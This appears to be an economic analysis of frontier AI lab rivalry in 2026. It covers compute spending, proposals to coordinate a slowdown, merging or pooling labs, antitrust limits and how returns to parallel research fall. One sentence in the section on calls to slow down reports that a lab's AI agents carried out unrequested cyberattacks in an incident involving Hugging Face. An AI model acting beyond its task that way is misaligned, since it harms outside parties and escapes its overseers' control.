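Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, applied this argument to models with public weights. In a July 17, 2026 post quoted by cloudmagazin (2026), he wrote that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist." He accepted that they help AI reach users quickly, but he argued that if every leading model soon has a free competitor, companies have less reason to spend billions on the next one, and the frontier moves more slowly.

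Ball had written in June, in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, that labs recover their costs in the few months after a release, before other companies' models catch up and margins shrink. He was objecting to government limits on who could use new models, but a rival that catches up sooner also shortens this period. If a lab has six months to earn its money back and open models cut that to three, it would have to earn twice as much per month to support the same research budget.

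A week after Ball's post, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argued the opposite. More than 200 companies and other organisations signed it, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI itself. They wrote that open models create rivalry among developers, cloud providers and applications, and that this competition "spurs innovation" and "drives down costs". They also defended distillation as a normal way to improve models, but accepted that unlawful copying of closed models is a problem.

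Ball and the letter's signatories mostly address different questions. Ball's claim is about who will pay for the next frontier model. The signatories are mainly concerned with how many people can use and adapt existing models, and they offer no evidence that open models increase spending at the frontier. They recommend that customers use frontier models only for the hardest problems and cheaper ones elsewhere, which would reduce the leading labs' revenue.

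Both sides have commercial interests, so those interests don't settle the argument. OpenAI sells access to closed models, Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and many of the other signatories build products on open models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest has taken over the discussion on all sides.

So far, open models show little sign of having deterred investment. They were about three or four months behind the leaders for much of 2026, yet OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute that year, and Anthropic had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute. Ball could still be right that the labs would have spent more if open models had been further behind. Long contracts also slow changes to budgets, so a loss of margins in 2026 might not reduce spending until 2028.

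### What the spending record can show

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, up from about $30 million in 2017 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). Epoch AI describes the $50 billion as triple the previous year's spending, which implies that OpenAI spent $16 billion to $17 billion in 2025. These totals include the cost of serving users.

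| Period | Average growth in OpenAI's compute spending |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2024 | 2.2-fold a year |
| 2024 to 2025 | about 2.5-fold |
| 2025 to 2026 (planned) | about threefold |

The table uses the earlier, uncertain estimate of $6.8 billion for 2024. Spending grew faster after other labs caught up with GPT-4. But it had already more than doubled each year on average over a period when OpenAI mostly had fewer close rivals, so rivalry can't have been the only reason for the growth.

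Several other causes would produce the same record. OpenAI gained hundreds of millions of users, and about half of its compute in 2025 went to serving them. Larger models and more experiments kept producing better results, which would have encouraged even a monopolist to spend more. If investors come to expect enormous profits from AI, existing labs get larger budgets and new labs enter the market, so spending and the number of rivals would rise together even if neither affected the other. Korinek and Vipra interpret the number of entrants as a sign of such expectations.

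Spending could also cause rivalry. OpenAI's investment in GPT-4 showed other companies that large models were worth building, and some of those companies became its competitors. A better test would compare labs' budgets just after a rival surprised them with the budgets they had planned the month before. Outsiders would need the labs' internal plans to run this test.

### GPT-5 and the pressure to release

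Rivalry affects how a lab uses its compute as well as how much it buys. Epoch AI argues that competition is one reason OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Until reasoning models appeared in 2024, most labs spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. The new methods made the later training productive enough to replace most of the pretraining. OpenAI could have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and perhaps got a much better one, but that would have required more experiments, training data and time.

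OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were consistently better at writing code and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI therefore pushed the new methods as far as it could on a smaller model, released that model in August 2025, and put off the rest of the work.

This is an inference from outside the company, and a lab without rivals might have done the same, because the later stage of training offered better returns for the money and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Rivalry explains why OpenAI hurried better than it explains why it chose this method. The smaller run also does not mean that OpenAI was investing less in research, because its total research compute was still growing.

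Competition for customers also diverts compute from research. OpenAI's total compute spending rose about 2.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, but its spending on research compute rose only about 1.8-fold, from $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. A forecast that assumed equal growth would have overestimated research compute spending by more than a third.

### Calls to slow down together

In 2026, people inside the labs began saying publicly that competition was making them go faster than they wanted. In July, employees of several labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the US government to support work on ways to control the pace of that automation.

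Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed with a plan on September 12. Labs would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would finally seek a global agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that coordination would let labs do more safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with speed limits and acknowledged that Anthropic's own lead "also accelerates the field."

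Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab gains by going fast whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Anthropic's statements fit this description. Lawfare quotes the company as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company won't go beyond outside evaluators unless the rest of the industry does.

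These statements are evidence that rivalry speeds up the labs, and they come from people who see the budgets and schedules, but the evidence is limited. Amodei attributed the acceleration since the summer to AI having become much better at building the next generation of AI, an ability that a sole lab would also have. Labs can also pause on their own, as OpenAI did with its model training after its AI agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. A slower pace wouldn't necessarily mean less research, because Amodei wants labs to use the time to make models safer.

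Critics reply that coordination would protect the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. Doctorow thinks fear of superintelligence gives the labs an excuse to stop competing. In August, Amodei had answered a similar charge about regulation by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting companies with low revenue (Fortune, 2026).

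On September 18, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They allege that public statements by the companies' leaders on September 12 amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for an antitrust exemption. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies needn't wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

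The subscribers and the executives they are suing both assume that the labs would progress more slowly if they stopped competing, but neither side has published an estimate of how much more slowly.

The answer depends partly on who stays outside the agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because China wouldn't join one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If the American labs halved their pace while Chinese labs, four months behind, kept going at full speed, the Chinese labs would catch up after eight months. In practice they would probably take longer, because some of their speed comes from copying and distilling American models, which would be improving more slowly.

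## Whether one pooled project would progress faster

If labs waste compute by repeating one another's experiments, merging the labs should speed up progress. In Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider merging all the leading Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They give reasons to expect both a speed-up and a slowdown, but they don't estimate the size of either.

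### What a merger would gain and lose

A single project could progress faster by using all the compute that separate companies now hold. But Forethought expects it to be more bureaucratic, and thinks that having fewer independent efforts could reduce innovation. China might also merge its own labs in response, or try to obstruct the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Some rivalry would remain, because teams inside the project could still compete with one another. Forethought finds the net effect on speed unclear. It tentatively thinks a merger would be a mistake because of the danger of concentrating so much power in one organisation.

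Rising costs will push the industry towards fewer labs, though not necessarily to just one. As in the earlier examples of excess entry, a second company enters whenever half the market's revenue would cover its costs, even if a single project would be cheaper overall. Forethought notes that the second project could still be worth its cost if competition produced enough extra innovation.

A merger could also cover only part of the work. Forethought suggests, as one option, a central project that does only pretraining and safety testing, then lets several companies train its models further and sell them. Forethought proposes this to limit the project's power, but it would also avoid paying for pretraining more than once while keeping some variety in the later stages. The saving might be modest, since final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending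 in 2024.

Critics of a merger add that a lab's speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire, which experiments to drop and how to debug a failing run. When several labs compete, the best-run one determines how fast the field advances, whereas a single project's speed depends on whatever management it gets. If the speeds of labs with equal compute have a standard deviation of 20%, the fastest of three will be about 17% faster than average, so a merged project with average management would be about 15% slower than the leader.

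Compute doesn't guarantee a good model. Meta's frontier lab had almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes Meta as still trying to catch up. Bad management could explain this, but so could the fact that Meta had only recently shifted its priorities towards frontier AI. A merged project could put the best lab's managers in charge, but with no competitors left, it would be hard to tell whether they were still doing well.

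### An Apollo-sized project

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated the largest training run that a US government project could do if it took over private companies' AI chips. They assumed that it would spend 0.8% of GDP, as NASA did at the peak of the Apollo programme, or about $244 billion a year. Three years of spending would allow a run of

0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3<sup>2</sup>) × 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP.

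The first 0.8 is the share of the money that goes on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, assuming a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. Each dollar initially buys 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips run at 40% of their peak speed. The final 2 accounts for the use of less precise arithmetic, which is twice as fast.

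This run would be about 300 times the size of the largest at the time, xAI's Grok 3, and about two years ahead of the trend. A second calculation, based on Nvidia's sales, gave 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Berg and Ho's headline figure is 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2027. They thought the government could find the 7.4 gigawatts of power required, which is more than New York City uses on average.

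Pooling accounts for about half of the two years. Berg and Ho calculate that if the project only combined existing compute and put the usual fraction of it into its largest run, that run would be four to five times larger. That is roughly one year's growth.

New money explains little of the second year. Berg and Ho expected American spending on AI hardware to average about $230 billion a year anyway, almost as much as the Apollo-sized budget. Most of the second year must therefore come from devoting an unusually large share of the country's AI chips to a single training run, which would leave few for experiments or for serving users.

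Government money would matter even less now. Epoch AI estimates that companies' capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026. Another $244 billion would add about a quarter. The gain from pooling has held up better. The five largest frontier labs together had about 3.6 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so merging all five labs would have put the project about 11 months ahead of OpenAI's schedule. A government could also take chips from other users, who had more than half of the world's AI compute.

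Even if researchers had the chips two years early, they might not be ready to use them that soon. Berg and Ho point out that labs prepare for a large run by doing a series of smaller ones in order, which takes time. Even GPT-4.5, a much smaller step up, took longer to train and needed more human effort than expected.

### A lab with a tenth of its compute

An informal estimate from 2026 covers the reverse case, in which an AI company loses 90% of its research compute. By that estimate, the company would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

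The estimate uses a modified version of the forecasting model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will reach milestones such as automating all coding. The modified version treats a lab's progress as one continuous training run. If the lab trains with T operations a year, and its methods have efficiency S, its effective compute E grows by T × S a year. Its rate of progress is therefore

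T × S ÷ E.

Cutting T by a factor of ten immediately cuts this rate by the same factor. But the lab keeps its best model and continues to find better methods, so S keeps rising while E grows slowly. The rate of progress recovers until E grows as fast as S, and from then on the lab improves only as fast as its methods do.

Methods also improve more slowly than before, for two reasons. The lab can run fewer experiments, which reduces its research effort by some factor r, smaller than ten. And because it has less compute, it needs better methods to reach any given level of capability, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. If β measures how quickly improvements get harder, the overall slowdown is

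(r × 10<sup>β</sup>)<sup>1 ÷ (1 + β)</sup>.

For example, if research effort falls by a factor of 3.6 and β is 1, the slowdown is the square root of 3.6 × 10, or sixfold. The slowdown would be 3.6-fold if improvements didn't get harder at all, and would approach tenfold if they got harder extremely quickly.

The interval of 3.5 to 8 comes from running the model many times with different assumptions. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast methods are improving today. Another important input, how strongly that improvement depends on experiment compute, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The median slowdown is closer to 5 for a cut made two years before AI automates coding.

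More common models multiply a lab's total past training compute by its current efficiency, and they handle a sudden cut in compute badly. If the cut applies to the total, the lab's best AI model instantly gets worse, which is absurd. If it applies only to future training, each new method still improves all the training the lab has ever done, so progress slows by only about half or less. The continuous-run model avoids both problems, but it assumes the lab never has to start a new AI model from scratch. Real labs sometimes do, so the true slowdown may be somewhat larger.

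Some critics of a merger suggest that a badly run lab could progress more slowly than a well-run one with a tenth of its budget. That is possible, but if the estimate is right that ten times the compute makes a lab six times as fast, the well-run lab would have to be more than six times as fast as the other with equal resources.

### Merging three equal labs

Suppose the same relation holds when compute increases. Speed is then proportional to compute raised to the power 0.78, because 10<sup>0.78</sup> is about 6. Merging three equal labs triples the compute, so the merged lab would be

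3<sup>0.78</sup> ≈ 2.35

times as fast as each lab was alone. The interval of 3.5 to 8 translates into a range of 1.8 to 2.7. (The exponent here covers everything a single lab does with its research compute, including final runs, so it isn't the parallel-research exponent λ.)

Adding chips may well help less than removing them hurts, because extra chips can't shorten steps that take a fixed time. The model also holds compute constant after the change. If compute instead grows fourfold a year, the merged lab always has the compute each separate lab would have nine and a half months later. It would progress faster for a while, but its lead would level off at about nine and a half months.

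The figure of 2.35 also assumes that the labs learned nothing from one another before the merger. Let s be the share of each rival's research that a lab already benefits from. This share is low if rivals keep their results secret, and also if they mostly repeat what the lab has done itself. If results are as good as chips, each lab already works as though it had 1 + 2s times its own compute, and the merger multiplies its speed by only

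(3 ÷ (1 + 2s))<sup>0.78</sup>.

That is too generous to separate labs, because a rival's results can't make a lab's own final training run any larger. The last two columns of the table correct for this by letting a rival's results help only with research, using the illustrative values of 3.6 and 1 from above. The break-even loss is how much speed the merged lab could lose to bureaucracy, poor management or lack of variety before the merger stopped being worthwhile.

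| Share of rivals' research already obtained | Speed after merger, results as good as chips | Break-even loss | Speed after merger, results help research only | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.35 | 57% | 2.35 | 57% |
| 25% | 1.71 | 42% | 2.10 | 52% |
| 50% | 1.37 | 27% | 1.94 | 48% |
| 75% | 1.15 | 13% | 1.82 | 45% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.73 | 42% |

Less variety would also slow a merged lab. Suppose three separate labs try effectively the same approach on 25% of research problems, and three teams under one management do so on 50%. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, merging lowers the chance that at least one works from 57% to 48%, a relative drop of about 16%. Combined with the 15% loss from average management, this would make the merged lab about 28% slower.

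With a loss of that size, merging labs that already get half the benefit of each other's research leaves the speed of progress roughly unchanged if research results are as useful as chips. If results help only with research, the merged lab is still about 40% faster. So the case for merging depends heavily on whether progress needs larger training runs or just more experiments. The modest size of most of Anthropic's 2026 training runs suggests that labs don't always want the largest run they could do.

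The calculation also assumes that the merged lab keeps the whole budget. If investors gave it a third less once it had no rivals, the gain in the 50% row would disappear in the case where results are as good as chips, even with perfect management.

### Renting chips to a rival

Labs can pool chips without merging. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the capacity at more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates the chips were equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 and half of xAI's.

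The chips were apparently worth more to Anthropic than to their owner. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for its Grok models. The site had an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations, and SpaceX ran into delays when it tried to link it to two other campuses more than ten miles away. xAI had moved its training to a newer data centre, Colossus 2. Anthropic was very short of compute. *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold.

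Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX soon got much bigger. *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (Bloomberg, 2026) put the price in May at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another AI lab, Reflection AI, is paying SpaceX $150 million a month.

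The 0.78 exponent implies that 25% more compute would have made Anthropic's research about 19% faster if the company had spread the Colossus 1 chips evenly across all its work. Losing half its compute would have slowed xAI's research by about 42%. The transfer would still have sped up progress at the frontier, because Anthropic was ahead. The actual effect on research was probably smaller, since Anthropic said the new capacity was for Claude subscribers, although it may have freed other chips for experiments.

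Renting chips from SpaceX doesn't give Anthropic access to xAI's results, including its failed experiments, so the deal reduces duplication only if SpaceX does less research of its own. That may be happening. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that Anthropic and Google now supply more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Elon Musk has warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI, and has sidelined some internal projects. If SpaceX continues this way, the rentals will have some of the same effects as a merger, including the loss of an independent line of research.

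A lab can also lose a rented data centre more easily than one it owns. From early 2027, either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Musk has also reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", in a statement quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it. Forlini reports that Anthropic has warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first and learn about its plans from the compute it orders.

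### Joint research and antitrust law

Labs could also keep their own chips and share some of their research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways to do this for safety work, such as exchanging incident reports, sharing compute and building models together for testing. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. This was a useful check, but it pooled very little, since neither company tested the other's unreleased models.

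American antitrust law makes some kinds of cooperation much riskier than others. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output without considering whether they had any benefits. For most other agreements, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead gives the example of two labs agreeing that one will serve businesses and the other consumers. This would be an obvious way to avoid duplication, but also one of the most clearly illegal, because it divides up a market.

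Joint research has more legal protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must weigh the benefits of a research joint venture before ruling it illegal. Companies that notify the government in advance can limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. The law's definition of a joint venture includes exchanging research information, so a contract to share the results of failed experiments might well qualify. Labs could then avoid some of the repeated dead ends that Akcigit and Liu model without merging, if they trusted one another's reports. The Act doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, and Felstead thinks Congress would have to amend it to cover an agreed pause in development.

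The more of their research the leading labs pooled, the harder the collaboration would be to defend under antitrust law. Until December 2024, government guidelines presumed that a research collaboration was lawful if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Felstead doubts that a similar rule would help frontier labs. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared everything, three such efforts would be hard to find outside the group.

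OpenAI makes a more ambitious promise in its charter, which is to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. According to the charter, this might typically happen once the project has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Felstead points out that OpenAI hasn't defined which projects would qualify, and that the resulting agreement could break antitrust law. Even if OpenAI kept the promise, the two labs would already have paid for most of the duplicated research by the time it started helping.

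## How returns fall as more research runs at once

By the earlier estimate, three equal labs that merged would be at most 2.35 times as fast as each was alone, not three times. Growth economists expect returns to fall like this when more research runs at once, and they describe it with an equation:

growth rate of technology = c × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>.

R is the research effort under way at a given time, measured in researchers, money or compute. A is the level the technology has reached, such as the efficiency of AI training methods. λ is the parallel-research exponent, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. The constant c only sets the units.

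If effort rises tenfold overnight, before A has had time to change, progress speeds up by a factor of 10<sup>λ</sup>.

| λ | Speed with twice the effort | Speed with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |

An additional researcher contributes λ times as much as the average existing one, or 40% as much if λ is 0.4. β determines how much growth slows over time as A rises. If β is 0.25, each doubling of A slows growth by 16% unless effort increases.

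### Why past trends don't reveal λ

The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This trend is consistent with a λ of either 1 or 0.6. If λ is 1, ideas must have become 18 times harder to find. If λ is 0.6, the larger workforce was only 18<sup>0.6</sup> ≈ 5.7 times as effective as the original one, so ideas need only have become 5.7 times harder to find.

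Estimates for AI have the same problem. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from an Epoch AI analysis of computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. When growth is steady, that ratio equals λ ÷ β, so λ = 0.7 with β = 0.5 fits as well as λ = 0.35 with β = 0.25. But if ten times as many researchers started work tomorrow, progress would be 5 times as fast in the first case and 2.2 times as fast in the second. A model that fits past data well can therefore still give a badly wrong estimate of what another lab would add.

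### Stepping on toes

Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, called the loss from λ being below 1 the "stepping on toes effect", referring to duplicated research. Their *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (1999) gives the example of two researchers who separately discover the same improvement in inkjet printing. It also includes in the effect races between companies to be first with a patent or product.

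In their model, each company is too small to notice its effect on everyone else's research. It expects additional spending to earn the average return, but society gains only λ times that return from the additional work. Frontier labs are much larger relative to their field. A lab that does a third of all the research also lowers the returns on its own work when it expands, so it has some reason to spend less.

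Jones and Williams estimated a lower bound for λ from studies of American industry. In those studies, raising research spending by an amount equal to 1% of output raised annual productivity growth by at least 0.3 percentage points. Industry spent about 2.2% of output on research, so a 1% increase in its research budget would equal 0.022% of output and raise growth by at least 0.0066 percentage points. Productivity was growing by 1.25% a year, so growth would be at least about 0.5% faster, which puts the lower bound for λ at about 0.5.

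Other estimates are lower. In 1992, the economist Samuel Kortum put the figure at about 0.2. Jones and Williams doubted his estimate because he used a different model and relied on patent counts, which had no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. But a later meta-analysis, which combined the results of many economic studies, also found an average of about 0.2. It found some evidence of publication bias, and studies that measured research effort by labour tended to produce higher estimates.

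These numbers describe whole economies with thousands of companies, so they are weak evidence about five AI labs. They also don't show that there is too much research. In a typical version of Jones and Williams' model, companies spend about the best amount on research when λ is 0.25. When λ is 0.5, the best amount is 1.7 times what they spend. The benefits to customers and later researchers outweigh the duplication unless λ is very low and interest rates are high.

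### The values in AI forecasts

Davidson and Houlden use λ = 0.6 in a model of what would happen if AI systems took over all the research at an AI company, though they say they are "not aware of good evidence" about the number. They also assume that half of software progress comes from researchers' labour and half from compute for experiments, which gives an exponent of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for the number of researchers. With the same chips, ten times as many researchers would together be only twice as productive.

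Faster researchers help more than additional ones, because a faster researcher can finish one step sooner and start the next. In this model, progress is 2.8 times as fast with 30 times as many researchers, and 5.5 times as fast if the existing researchers think 30 times faster.

Davidson and Houlden apply λ in two different ways. In their main model it covers labour and compute together, so ten times as much of both gives 10<sup>0.6</sup> ≈ 4 times the speed. When they compare faster researchers with additional ones, it covers only labour. Compute then keeps its full exponent of 0.5, and ten times as much of both gives 10<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 6.3 times the speed. The difference hardly affects their conclusions, because they hold compute constant, but it matters for rival labs, because a new lab brings chips as well as researchers.

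Another common figure, 0.43, is an exponent for compute alone. It comes from interviews for *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research for the AI 2027 scenario. AI researchers estimated how much their progress would slow if they had a tenth of the compute. An exponent of 0.43 means they would work at 37% of their normal speed. Davidson and Houlden report the answer as "40% slower", which would imply an exponent of only 0.22. They may have meant 40% of normal speed, which would give 0.40. Either way, the figure rests on a few people's guesses about a cut none of them had experienced.

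An informal calculation from the same interviews gives an exponent of 0.32 for the number of researchers. Adding the two exponents gives 0.75 for a lab that expands its staff and its chips together. This is close to the 0.78 used in the merger estimate, although that figure also covers final training runs.

The lowest value of λ in regular use is 0.4. It appears in discussions of a thought experiment comparing an ordinary AI company with an automated one that has 50 times as many workers, each thinking 50 times faster. At this value, having 50 times as many workers helps only as much as making the original workers about five times faster. The person who proposed 0.4 called it about the harshest penalty he had heard of and believed it came from studies of software engineering.

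| Value | What increases | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.2 | Research across an economy | Average of many economic studies |
| 0.5 or more | Research across an economy | Jones and Williams' calculation from industry data |
| 0.3 | Researchers at one lab, with the same chips | Davidson and Houlden's assumptions |
| 0.43 | Compute at one lab, with the same researchers | Interviews with AI researchers |
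| 0.6 to 0.8 | Researchers and compute at one lab | Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, applied in two ways |
| 0.4 | Parallel workers, compared with faster ones | A recollection of software engineering studies |

Values of 0.3 and 0.43 are too low for judging what a new lab adds, because each holds either chips or researchers fixed. A range of 0.6 to 0.8 is a better starting point, but it describes a single lab whose researchers can see one another's results. Secrecy between separate labs would lower the value.

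λ also depends on what counts as effort. Davidson and Houlden suggest that the most important experiments use about as much compute as a leading model's training run. If a lab gets ten times as much compute but also makes its largest runs ten times bigger, it can't run any more of these experiments, so its effort has risen tenfold in FLOP but not at all in the number of such experiments. Skeptics point out that the transformer and several other major advances came from experiments that were tiny by today's standards.

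### Four causes in one number

Ten labs can make less than ten times as much progress as one for several reasons, and λ measures their combined effect. One reason is that rivals repeat each other's experiments because they can't see the results. Only this reason depends on the researchers working for different companies.

Adding researchers to a single organisation makes their work harder to coordinate. Ten researchers form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a large lab needs managers, meetings and documents to keep people from getting in each other's way.

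Returns also fall because some work has to happen in sequence. In the earlier example where every lab needed six months of preparation, five labs were 3.7 times as fast as one. That corresponds to λ = 0.81, although none of the loss came from duplication.

Additional projects also tend to be weaker, because researchers start with the ideas they find most promising. Suppose a field has 100 ideas with a 10% chance of working and 900 with a 3% chance. Testing the best 100 yields 10 discoveries on average, and testing all 1,000 yields 37. Ten times the effort produces 3.7 times as many discoveries, which makes λ about 0.57, even though nobody tested the same idea twice.

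Rivalry therefore explains only part of the gap between λ and 1. At λ = 0.6, ten labs are four times as fast as one instead of the ideal ten times, a loss of a factor of 2.5. If repetition between rivals caused a quarter of that loss on a logarithmic scale, ending it would make them 2.5<sup>0.25</sup> ≈ 1.26 times as fast, or about five times as fast as one lab. Merging the labs would end the repetition but add coordination work, and it would not reduce the losses from sequential steps or weaker projects. Nobody has measured how large each cause is in AI. A forecaster who applies λ and then deducts more for repeated work may count the same loss twice.

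### Trammell's ceiling

With a fixed λ, enough effort can make progress arbitrarily fast. Even at λ = 0.4, a millionfold increase in research would make progress 250 times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI economist Trammell (2026) finds this implausible and argues that today's tools limit how much research people can usefully do at once.

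The example with six months of preparation has such a limit. Going from five labs to fifty cuts the expected wait from 18 months to 7.2, a λ of 0.4. Going from fifty to 500 cuts it only to 6.1 months, a λ of 0.07. The λ of 0.81 for the step from one lab to five would greatly overestimate the speedup from either of these larger increases.

Trammell adds a quantity called parallelization technology, which is whatever lets people divide research, run the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator is one example, because engineers can use it to test many changes to a factory at once. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is another. The scarcer of research effort and parallelization technology limits effective research.

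This matters most if AI systems take over AI research, because better methods would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better methods. Models of this feedback can produce dramatic results. In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, fully automating software research, along with 5% automation elsewhere, led to a singularity within six years. Trammell thinks the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, and distinguishes three cases:

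1. It improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The usual models are then right.
2. It improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research effort. Growth still explodes, but it takes longer.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell doesn't estimate which case applies. He thinks a shortage of research effort has usually been the tighter limit, so a fixed λ may be good enough to estimate what a sixth lab would add. Using a fixed λ to forecast the effect of a thousandfold increase in AI researchers is much riskier.

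What the ceiling means for rival labs depends on its cause. If one organisation can coordinate only so many researchers, a second lab with its own managers can still add something after the first has reached its limit. If the limit is the time a training run takes, the second lab has to wait just as long.

Trammell also expects automation to change coordination. Copies of one model can share code and experiment logs without years of training, which could raise the ceiling substantially, but only once. However, today's copies produce similar ideas. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

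Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling directly. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as improving the efficiency of NanoGPT, a small public program for training language models. They could see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Because every group would start from the same program, the experiment could separate λ from β much better than historical data can. To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers could compare 50 agents working as one team with another 50 split into five teams that hide their results from each other.

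### Teams of AI agents

Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) come close to parts of this proposal. One used a "hidden profile", a type of test from social psychology in which a group has all the facts it needs but no member does. Suppose four people must choose between options A and B. All four know the same three arguments for A, and each also knows a different argument for B. Each person therefore prefers A, although the group as a whole has four arguments for B and only three for A.

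Anthropic had groups of four AI agents discuss and then vote on problems of this kind about hiring, investment and buying property. With most of the models it tested, the majority chose the better option in only 17% to 36% of 400 runs, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, were right about 85% of the time.

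*Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) reports a similar gap between groups and single agents for GPT-4.1 and five other models. Human groups also tend to fail these tests, because they talk mostly about what everyone already knows.

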